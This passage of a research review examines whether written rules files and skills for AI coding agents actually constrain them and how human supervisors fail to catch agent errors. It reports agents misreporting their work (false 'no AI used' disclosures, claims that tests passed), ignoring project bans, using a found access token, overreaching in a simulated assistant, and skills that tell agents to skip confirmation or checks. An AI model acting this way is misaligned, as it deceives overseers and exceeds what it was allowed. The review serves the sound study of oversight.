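| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines carried stamps, 38.3% of participants thought that the unstamped ones had been checked and verified, although they had been told in the instructions that unchecked headlines would also have no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced this proportion to 16.0%, and the extra willingness to share unstamped headlines disappeared.

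Trusting an unstamped headline more was partly reasonable. With only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that even someone who updates their beliefs perfectly should find unstamped headlines more credible. The false headlines that the fact-checkers haven't reached benefit too. On the figures in the table, a stamp reduced the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while going unstamped among stamped ones increased it by 6.4. Stamps would therefore increase the sharing of false news overall if they covered less than about a third of it. (Pennycook and colleagues caution that the side effect may be smaller when people know that most headlines are unchecked.)

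A harness that blocks some commands could produce a similar effect. A supervisor who sees it refuse `psql` may assume that it has vetted whatever it allows, including a Python script that opens its own connection to the production database. If deny rules enforce only some lines in a rules file, supervisors may also trust the other lines more. The experiment supports the claim that people believe in protections they don't have. It is weaker evidence that they check less, because participants judged headlines at a glance and the researchers didn't measure any effort to verify them.

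### A feeling of control

Protection against one danger can distract people from another that it doesn't cover. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, tested this with personal information. People can control whether they publish something about themselves, but have much less control over what others do with it afterwards.

The first of their three studies asked 132 students to fill in profiles for a supposed new campus website. Half were told that the site would definitely publish their profile, and the rest were told that it would publish a random half of the profiles. Random selection reduced each student's risk, but also their control. Students answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions when publication was certain and 61.5% when it was random.

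A lower chance of publication might also have made the survey seem less worthwhile to the students. To test this, Brandimarte and colleagues compared how much the students wrote in answer to open-ended questions about their courses and found no significant difference.

In the second study, with 200 students, the researchers also varied whether teaching staff could see the site. Students disclosed less when staff could see it, but the effect was smaller among those whose profiles were certain to appear. Feeling in control of publication seemed to make students pay less attention to who would read their profiles.

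The third study asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. Some read that answering a question automatically allowed the researchers to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box to permit publication, either once for the whole survey or separately for each question. Students disclosed more when they had a box to tick, and most when they had one for each question. In another group, every student also agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which made it much easier to identify them.

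Reduced worry explains only part of this. When Brandimarte and colleagues accounted for the students' reported privacy concerns, the estimated effects of explicit control fell by about an eighth to a quarter. The rest must come from something else, such as attention, the form of the question, or a concern the survey didn't measure.

These students controlled the protection themselves. DePaul University's press release *Privacy policies influence consumer behavior online, new study finds* describes research on people who believe a company is protecting them, which is closer to the situation of a supervisor who assumes the harness will enforce a rule. When privacy seemed hard to manage, people shared more if they thought a technology company was actively managing it, and less if they thought they were managing it themselves.

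Both lines of work support the claim that feeling protected makes people take more risk. But disclosing a secret is different from failing to check a command. Brandimarte and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no objective standard for how much disclosure was too much, so they could show only that people responded to the wrong things.

### Risk compensation outside the laboratory

Brandimarte and colleagues present their results as a version of the seat-belt effect. They cite research suggesting that people who wear seat belts drive more recklessly, and that this has increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

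Just as figures for drivers alone would omit any harm to pedestrians, a study of coding agents could miss harm to customers if it measured only how developers fared. A developer who relaxes because of a rule may save time, while a customer whose order disappears bears most of the loss.

The road studies since Peltzman's point to only a partial offset, but accident totals are a poor test of whether belief in a protection makes people less careful. A fall in deaths could mean that drivers behaved exactly as before, or that they became more reckless but the belts saved more lives than the recklessness took. Death counts show whether the safeguard helped, but researchers have to observe people's behavior to find out whether they became less careful.

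Partly automated cars are a better comparison, since the driver supervises while the car does some of the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Some found that mental workload was less suitable than in manual driving, while others found it was similar. As in the flight simulator, though, these drivers were responding to a machine that was visibly doing the work, not to a written promise about what it wouldn't do.

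### From the laboratory to a coding session

The circuit-board task took about 90 minutes and the flight simulation two hours in all, while a developer may work with the same agent and rules file for months. The 1993 experiment suggests that monitoring can decline within 20 minutes, but sessions this short can't show whether it keeps declining over months. Supervisors may approve more habitually with time, or a near miss may make them careful again. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that both experts and novices are prone to it, which is some reason to doubt that the problem will fade by itself.

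The tasks were also artificial, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants with no stake in the outcome may take less care than a developer would, but people who know that researchers are observing them may take more, and Cymek and colleagues think loafing could be stronger in real workplaces. Their students also knew which three kinds of defect to look for and had a picture of a sound board beside them. A supervisor has no such reference for a harmful command, which may differ from a harmless one only in the server address. Such commands are probably also much rarer than the circuit-board defects, which numbered 96 in 320 images.

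The most important difference is that the safeguards in the monitoring, inspection and headline experiments worked most of the time, and participants could see them working. The flight simulator's routine caught malfunctions, the marks on the circuit boards were correct for 91 of 96 defects, and the "FALSE" stamps were accurate. But when a line in CLAUDE.md keeps an agent from running a command, the supervisor sees no sign of it. Supervisors might trust such a line more than the robot because they have never seen it fail, or less because they have never seen it do anything.

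## How many written rules are enforced, and how often agents follow them

Of the open-source projects with agent instructions that Zarzycki examined, 80.9% mark at least one rule as mandatory. How much protection such a rule gives depends on whether software enforces it and, if not, on how often agents follow it.

### Security rules and the controls that match them

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule.

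Yan found the files through a GitHub search on 14 August 2026. A program split them into lines and sentences and kept the 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never" or "ask before". A language model then judged whether breaking each one could cause a security or privacy harm, and whether Claude Code had a control that could apply the same rule without extra code. It classed 870 as security rules and judged that Claude Code had such a control for 144 of them, or 16.6%.

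A match was supposed to cover the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and who must approve it. A control that would also block many safe actions did not count. "Do not run rails credentials", which refers to a command for managing a web application's stored secrets, has a match because a deny rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because permission rules are based on commands and file paths and can't detect a password inside a file. Another rule allowed `npm publish`, the command that releases a JavaScript package, only when the team was making a release. A deny rule would block every release, and an approval prompt would appear whether or not a release was due.

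The language model often accepted partial matches of this last kind. Two security practitioners therefore labelled 180 of the passages independently, without seeing the model's answers, and settled their disagreements afterwards. By their strict standard, only about 35% of the model's matches were real. The model also missed about a third of the security rules. Correcting for both errors turns 144 matches among 870 rules into roughly 50 among 1,160, which agrees with Yan's main estimate of 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%). Under a looser standard, where a control only had to target the right command, path or web domain, one practitioner's labels gave an estimate of 14.3%.

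The range is wide mainly because people can disagree about what counts as protection. The strict standard suits a supervisor who wants to stop checking for a danger. But a partial control can also help. For example, if the agent had to prompt the supervisor before every `npm publish`, a supervisor who read the prompt would catch an unwanted release.

Software may enforce a smaller share of the rules in these projects than the range suggests, because Yan checked whether Claude Code offers a suitable control but not whether the team had switched it on. The share could also be higher, because the count leaves out hooks, automated checks on a team's servers and limits outside the agent, such as a restricted database password.

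A rule's wording is a weak indicator of whether it is enforced. By the language model's generous count, 23% of the security rules built around "never" had matching enforcement, compared with 19% for "do not", 25% for "always" and 7% for "must", all with wide margins of error. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because a developer who adds a security rule gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

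The sample has limits too. A practitioner who read 50 of the files in full found that the search for rule words had caught only 66.3% of their security rules. Most of the projects were obscure, and 58% had no stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. In a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, the language model found matches for 25.1% of the security rules, but nobody checked those labels by hand.

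Zarzycki's census of popular projects does not measure enforcement, but it gives a reason to doubt that supervisors always know whether anything enforces their rules. In about a third of the projects whose instructions have a recorded history, Zarzycki found a trace of text from a generator, a tool or a source shared with other projects, or an AI marker on the change that created the file. The census also found that 74.0% of the instructions give no reason. A supervisor who inherits an unexplained prohibition may have no easy way to learn whether its author also set up a control to enforce it.

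### What simple code could enforce

Engineers can often write a check where no ready-made control exists. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They concluded that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that simple checks would be enough for 95% of those, or about 70% of all the requirements.

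In one example, an airline's customer service agent is instructed not to cancel a booking if the passenger has already flown part of the trip. If the rule exists only as text, the agent can still cancel the booking. The airline's software could instead look up the flight and block the cancellation.

Hong and colleagues also tried such checks. Agents given the requirements only as written instructions broke enforceable ones in 20 to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a check refuses an action, the agent gets clear feedback and looks for a permitted way to finish.

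Using a better model also helped. On the benchmark that includes the airline agent, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. A company that can't tolerate even one leaked patient database would still want the check.

The 74% and Yan's 4.4% measure different things. Yan counted only settings that need no code, while Hong and colleagues allowed engineers to write new checks and studied agents with narrow jobs. An airline agent acts through a small set of functions, such as one for cancelling a booking, and software can easily inspect what the agent passes to them. A coding agent can run almost any shell command, so a check has to determine what a piece of free text will do.

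The three benchmarks were also unusually precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 85% stated no requirement clear enough to verify. Many lines in rules files are similarly vague. For example, no program can enforce "be careful with customer data" until somebody decides what that means.

The 74% figure therefore doesn't carry over to coding agents, but code could clearly enforce some of the unmatched rules in Yan's sample. A scanner can look for passwords before each commit (a saved set of changes), and a linter (a program that searches code for forbidden patterns) can enforce a ban on a particular function. Researchers have also built tools that turn written rules into checks.

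### How often agents follow the rules they read

When no software enforces a rule, its value depends on whether the agent follows it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined this in real projects by matching 621 versions of rules files with 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while those versions were current.

A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a small program for each one to test whether a commit complied. The researchers kept a program only if it passed invented test cases and agreed well enough with another program written separately for the same instruction. They could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit. Agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% some of the time.

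If agents do tend to follow a given rule either always or never, supervisors can learn a lot from a few observations, because a rule that has held several times will probably hold again. But much of the evidence is thin. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, so those could only be scored as "always" or "never" followed.

Among the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% either in every relevant commit or in none. Small samples don't fully explain this pattern. If agents followed every instruction in a random 60% of commits, five commits would all have the same result only about 9% of the time.

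Faulty checking programs are a more serious worry. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 71.3% correctly tested what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example in the rules file as a literal requirement, which could make a program fail an agent every time. Other programs reported compliance whenever they found nothing relevant to test. Voria and colleagues filtered out irrelevant commits to avoid this, but any they missed counted as compliant. These errors would inflate the numbers of rules that agents appear never to follow or always to follow, so the 37.3% is not a dependable measure of how many rules agents ignore.

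The study also provides little evidence about the rules that matter most for preventing harm. The researchers could check only instructions that leave evidence in the changed files, which excludes even a simple one such as "run the linter" and would also exclude a rule against touching the production database. About half of the instructions they could check concerned details of how to write the code, and only 18 were security rules.

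Voria and colleagues also did not compare projects with and without a given rule. An agent that always follows a naming convention might have used it even without a written rule.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) compared Claude Code sessions with and without a single rule. In 1,450 of the 1,650 sessions, a rules file told the agent to start every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, which had no use in the task. In the other 200 sessions, which had no rules file, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never included the comment. When the rule was on the second line of a 250-line file, the study's main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, included the comment in 67.7% of functions.

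The rule raised compliance from zero to about two-thirds of functions, but the rest still did not comply, even though the rule was short, clear and easy to follow.

Developers often try to improve compliance by tidying the rules file. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from top to bottom, spread the instructions over several files and added a contradictory instruction in a second file. None had a detectable effect on compliance. The evidence of no effect is fairly strong for length and contradiction, but for position and the number of files, the experiment can rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

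The task mattered much more. The agents complied in 84.4% of functions when they built a button and in 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, and at that rate the odds would halve after about 12 functions.

The actual decline was uneven. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a new test. If the pattern holds up, a supervisor who checks the first function and skims the rest will overestimate how often the agent follows the rules.

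Newer models may follow written rules more often. Claude Opus 4.7 included the comment in 82.0% of the functions it wrote, compared with 54.9% for Opus 4.6. McMillan cautions that the two models ran on different versions of Claude Code, which may explain some of the difference.

Under the earlier cost model, a database rule that worked as well as McMillan's would be well worth having, but the supervisor should keep inspecting. McMillan's rule concerned a harmless comment rather than a dangerous command, so a real database rule could work much better or worse.

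### Extra steps and prohibitions

Written rules can also improve what supervisors learn from an agent. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. This helps supervisors who rely on an agent's closing summary, and it required no new control.

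Agents seem to find it harder to follow a rule that requires them to stop than one that gives them something extra to do, such as reporting obstacles. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 real problems from 49 open-source projects. Some of the projects ban AI-written contributions. Others require contributors to disclose their use of AI, run particular checks or leave certain steps to a person. The researchers asked the agents to fix the problem and prepare a contribution, but did not mention these rules.

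Agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 (3.5%) of the 347 runs in which the harness didn't load the rule automatically. Of the 248 violations in these runs, 242 happened without the agent ever opening the file. Projects often put these rules in documents for human contributors, such as CONTRIBUTING.md, which the harness doesn't normally load.

Yang and colleagues then tried quoting the rule in AGENTS.md. In a separate test, they let an agent work unaided and, if it broke the rule, sent it one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

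| What the rule requires | Unaided | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one corrective message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Don't contribute, because the project bans AI | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | – | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule helped most agents with disclosure but barely changed how often they ran the checks. A direct message fixed most failures of both kinds but did little to make agents follow the bans. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs after being asked to withdraw it. The figures for leaving a step to a person are rough because they come from nine or ten runs per agent.

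Yang and colleagues conclude that agents readily extend their work but resist undoing it. But the bans are an extreme test. The researchers had asked the agent to fix the problem, so it could obey the ban only by refusing the whole task because of a line in a file. The agents also only prepared their contributions in a sandbox, and in practice a person might still have decided not to submit them. A rule against touching the production database usually leaves another way to finish the job, so agents may follow it far more often. The results for the bans are more relevant to cases where the forbidden action looks like the only way to finish.

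Some agents also falsely ticked a box stating that no AI was involved, or wrote that all tests had passed when the session log contained no such tests. A supervisor who checked compliance by reading the agent's account would have been wrongly reassured.

### A rules file and a blocking gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a written rule directly with an enforced control. Dhuri published the predictions and analysis code before the experiment, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri turned off their approval prompts and gave them either a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of similar length or no file.

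Three of the agents also faced four boundaries, each marking something they were not supposed to do. In these runs, the rules file had one extra rule about the boundary. At three of the boundaries, the agents dealt with a mock online service, and Dhuri could put a gate in front of it, an ordinary program that blocked and recorded forbidden requests.

Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the rules file, first with no gate and then with one. Because of an error in the script that launched the runs, the gate was always on for both groups at those three boundaries. Dhuri could count how often the agents tried to cross a boundary, but not how often they would have crossed it without the gate. The study therefore could not make its main comparison, between the protection from the file and the protection from the gate.

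With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked every attempt. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs.

The difference between three attempts and two could easily be chance. Even without the script error, the experiment was too small to settle the matter, since it had 15 runs per boundary for each type of file and Dhuri had set a minimum of 20 for any verdict. One secondary count does favour the rules file. An access token that OpenCode had found in the project and used reached the service in all five runs without the file and in none of the five with it. The gate blocked one attempt to use the token with the file in place, so the rule didn't entirely stop the behaviour.

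All five blocked attempts came from OpenCode. Claude Code and Codex made none in 60 runs, with or without the rules file. A developer who supervised only those two agents with the rules file in place would have seen no blocked attempts and could easily have credited the file by mistake.

The rules file had a clearer effect on the quality of the work. On ordinary programming tasks, Codex passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

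Codex had applied one of the rules too broadly. The rule required certain requests to carry a unique key, so that a program that receives the same payment request twice charges the customer only once. Codex also required the key where the task hadn't asked for it, so the hidden tests, which sent no key, failed. The file also told agents to implement exactly what the task required. Dhuri hadn't planned for these two rules to conflict and accepts that Codex's reading was defensible.

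In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did. The error came from obeying a written rule, and for a supervisor who had only Codex's tests, it would be a silent defect, an error that the available checks do not reveal.

Dhuri ran each task once under each condition and wrote both the rules and the hidden tests. The 11 steps come from four small projects, so they do not show how often this would happen elsewhere. The experiment also had little chance to show a benefit. Dhuri looked for several kinds of bug that the rules were meant to prevent, and the agents produced none of them with or without the file.

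### Shared instructions that loosen oversight

A supervisor who reads the whole rules file may still not know all the instructions an agent will receive. Many agents can load skills, which are shared packages of instructions for particular jobs, such as publishing a new version of a program. The agent sees a short description of each installed skill and loads the full text when a task needs it.

Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub projects. They found that 5.8% contain an instruction that loosens human oversight, for instance by telling the agent to push code without confirmation, and 16.9% contain one that tightens it. In a sample they labelled by hand, 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, and the rest applied only in particular situations, such as automated test runs.

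The figures for whole skills come from an automated classifier. On a hand-labelled test set, it found 61% of the loosening instructions, and 70% of its flags were correct. Because it missed more instructions than it wrongly flagged, the true share is probably somewhat above 5.8%.

About a third of these instructions concern options such as `-y`, which answers yes in advance to an installer's question, and most are there to keep work moving. But they are more common in skills that can do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one.

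A skill can contradict the project's own rules. For example, CLAUDE.md might tell the agent to ask before pushing code while a skill tells it not to, and the model receives both instructions. Sanko and Tian counted instructions but did not test which one agents follow when two conflict. In McMillan's experiment, a contradictory instruction had no detectable effect, but the conflict concerned a comment.

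A skill can't switch off an approval prompt that the harness enforces, but it can lead the agent to bypass other checks. For example, the `--no-verify` option in Git, a version-control program, skips checks that a team has set to run before each commit. The damage a skill can do is therefore mostly limited to written rules and checks that have a built-in bypass.

Supervisors can't rely on a skill's popularity or on security scanners to protect them from such skills. Skills from projects with more stars were no less likely to contain loosening instructions. The better of two scanners that Sanko and Tian tested caught 46% of the loosening instructions, and only 27% of the passages it flagged were loosening instructions. When developers edited their copy of a skill, they left the original's instructions on oversight unchanged in about 93% of cases. But among groups of near-identical skills that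 contain loosening instructions, 2.4% of the groups account for half of all the copies, so corrections by a few authors could reach a large share of the projects that use these skills.

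## Experiments with people supervising AI agents and reviewing AI-written code

If an agent breaks a rule that no software enforces, its supervisor may be the only safeguard left. Several recent experiments measured how well people supervise AI systems, either by reviewing AI-written code or by approving an AI assistant's actions. None of them gave people a rules file, so they are only indirect evidence about written rules.

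### Code that passes the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Most rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers. In each task, participants asked the agent for one function, which it wrote straight into the file. They could then read the function, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it.

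Before submitting a solution, participants had to run and pass a set of automatic checks. They couldn't see what the checks tested. According to their instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

The researchers controlled the agent's first version of each function. It was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind per round. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had really done.

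One of the silent defects was in a billing function that was supposed to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds too, so if a gym charged a member $40 and then refunded it, the function returned $40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the defect. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't either, because the function handled those correctly. To find the defect, a participant had to test a charge together with a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

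Nine of the 12 people who had this version of the billing task fixed the defect. The hardest defect was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. It also merged classes when one ended exactly when the next began, and only one of 12 people fixed that. Across all the tasks, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

In the other 43 cases, participants handed over faulty code, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished good work from bad. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Seeing their results after that round did not significantly improve the match between confidence and performance.

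### Where the checking failed

Most of the people who missed a defect had made some effort to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each case, and their counts give this breakdown of the 43 failures:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
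| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

The general checks included asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. The six cases at the top look like complacency, and the five in which participants had the evidence in front of them look more like automation bias. The 23 in between are harder to classify because the participants did check, but in ways that couldn't expose the error. A reminder to check the agent's work probably wouldn't have helped them much.

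Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's view that supervising a job takes the skills needed to do it.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair itself, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have caught the missed defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing when they succeeded (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged supervisors by how much they typed could therefore rate the less successful ones higher. Eye movements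 and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect but missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. However, finding a bug may itself make people feel thorough.

Participants caught 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They went beyond the required checks about 92% of the time in both rounds, but in the second they recognised the defect more often, and their checks seemed better aimed at the requirements. One participant was surprised to learn of a failure in the first round and began to suspect traps. Because everyone saw their results, the experiment can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice.

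Like written rules, the automatic checks give real but incomplete protection. Some participants treated a pass as sufficient even though they had heard that the checks were incomplete. One, referring to the pre-merge check and other test cases, recalled that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". This suggests that telling supervisors a rule has gaps may not be enough. They may also need to know where the gaps are and how to test for them.

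But every participant had the same checks, so the study can't show that a passing check made anyone less careful. Participants might have missed just as many defects without any checks. They also had little at stake. One said the tasks felt unimportant and didn't justify more effort, which may have been reasonable for a laboratory exercise.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected people to examine the agent's next piece of work more closely after a visible failure, but they found no overall sign of this. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

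Half of the cases in the "before" group came after a visible failure, which weakens that comparison. Each participant did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

The timing of the failure seemed to matter more. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. (These add up to 13 of 35, one fewer than the 40% implies.) The failure may have put people on alert, and a single success may have been enough to relax them again.

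Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, and the evidence for it is thin. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), though it remained after the researchers accounted for task difficulty. The drop was also larger than expected. If the alert's effect had simply worn off, performance should have returned to around 39%, but it fell to 9%. Either a correct task made people much less careful than at the start, or these six people did unusually badly for some other reason.

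If the effect is real, it would be bad news for written rules, which agents often break without any visible failure.

### Confidence with and without AI

The idea that AI tools give programmers a false sense of security goes back at least to Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. They gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of the participants could use an AI assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model that shares its name with the company's current agent. The other 14 worked without an assistant.

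Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. When asked to add a record to a database, 36% of those with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form field. Yet on every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Among participants with the assistant, those who wrote secure code tended to trust it less.

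The result became well known, but the statistical evidence for it is not especially strong. When Perry and colleagues analyzed the tasks together, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

A later experiment suggests that programmers can be overconfident even without AI. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to set up a secure connection and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the harder program to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

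None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but few realised that their code fell short. When asked whether they had solved the task securely, they disagreed in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it. The lower rate with Copilot is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' finding, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these ratings.

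Only two of the developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later returned to the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code against security best practices. It then corrected 13 of 14 cases in which a program could use an outdated security protocol, but left several other flaws. As with the silent defects, checking worked better when someone specified the kind of problem to look for.

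These results make the 79% figure from *Looks Fine to Me* harder to interpret. Nobody in that experiment worked without an agent, so the high confidence may be what programmers usually feel when they finish a task. The figure therefore isn't evidence that agents, or the safeguards around them, create overconfidence. Overconfidence still matters for oversight, because an overconfident supervisor will stop checking too soon, whatever the cause.

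### Code with an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers are more careful when told that an AI system wrote the code. In the study, 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. In two of the files, a label said that an AI tool had written certain sections. The files actually came from human-written code that predated the release of ChatGPT and Copilot, to which the researchers had added some faults. Each section had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code itself couldn't explain the result.

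People looked longer at a section when it had the label. The increase was negligible for very short sections but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line section. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped from one point to the next. Short jumps usually indicate close reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Many participants believed they had read it more thoroughly.

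Besides naming the author, the label highlighted the section and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used that prompt in their review, and they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with it. An experiment with a label that only named the author would be needed to separate this effect from suspicion of AI.

Khojah and colleagues also didn't measure how many faults people found. That gap is important because people can look without noticing faults, as the circuit-board experiment suggested.

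A label that hints at risk can therefore attract attention, at least as measured by viewing time. A rules file reassures people instead and might have the opposite effect, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Standing rules for an everyday assistant

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closer to testing how rules affect the people who write them. This study is separate from the one that counted security rules in CLAUDE.md files. Its 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions, which covered email, a trip to the airport and travel plans.

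Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including attempts to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the participant's private messages and permanently delete an old work timesheet. Every prompt included a plain description of the action, with any amount of money or recipient.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model had allowed eight actions in advance and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first wrote rules by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The software then applied these rules. Five routine actions,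 such as searching the inbox, fell outside the four categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and about 15 points less than the model-reviewed group. The second difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through, and the rule-writers felt no less in control than the others.

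The rules themselves settled very little. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. They did this even where a firm rule would have cost them nothing. Every attempt to access private information in the script was overreach, but only 10 people chose "never" for that category. (They couldn't know this when they wrote the rule.)

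Most of the overreaching actions that went ahead did so because people approved them. The 35 rule-writers each faced seven overreaching actions, 245 in total, and 148 went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these when prompted, and only 15 ran because of a "do it automatically" rule.

### Did writing rules make people less careful?

These results may mean that writing rules made people feel protected, so they paid less attention to the prompts. That would support the case against written rules, but several other explanations need to be ruled out first.

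The 67% approval rate covers only actions that reached a prompt. Someone who strongly objected to the assistant reading private messages could forbid it in advance and never see that prompt, so the people who did see it were probably more willing to approve it. In the other two groups, everyone saw all seven prompts.

A rough calculation shows that this selection could account for at most about half of the 27-point gap in approval rates. Even if the rule-writers had refused all 46 overreaching actions that their rules settled in advance, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% among the people who were asked to approve each action. The remaining gap of at least 14 points needs another explanation.

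How Yan recruited participants raises a different concern. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone, to bring it closer in size to the others. These later recruits may have been more easygoing. The result was similar without them, with rule-writers blocking 25 points less overreach than those who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40).

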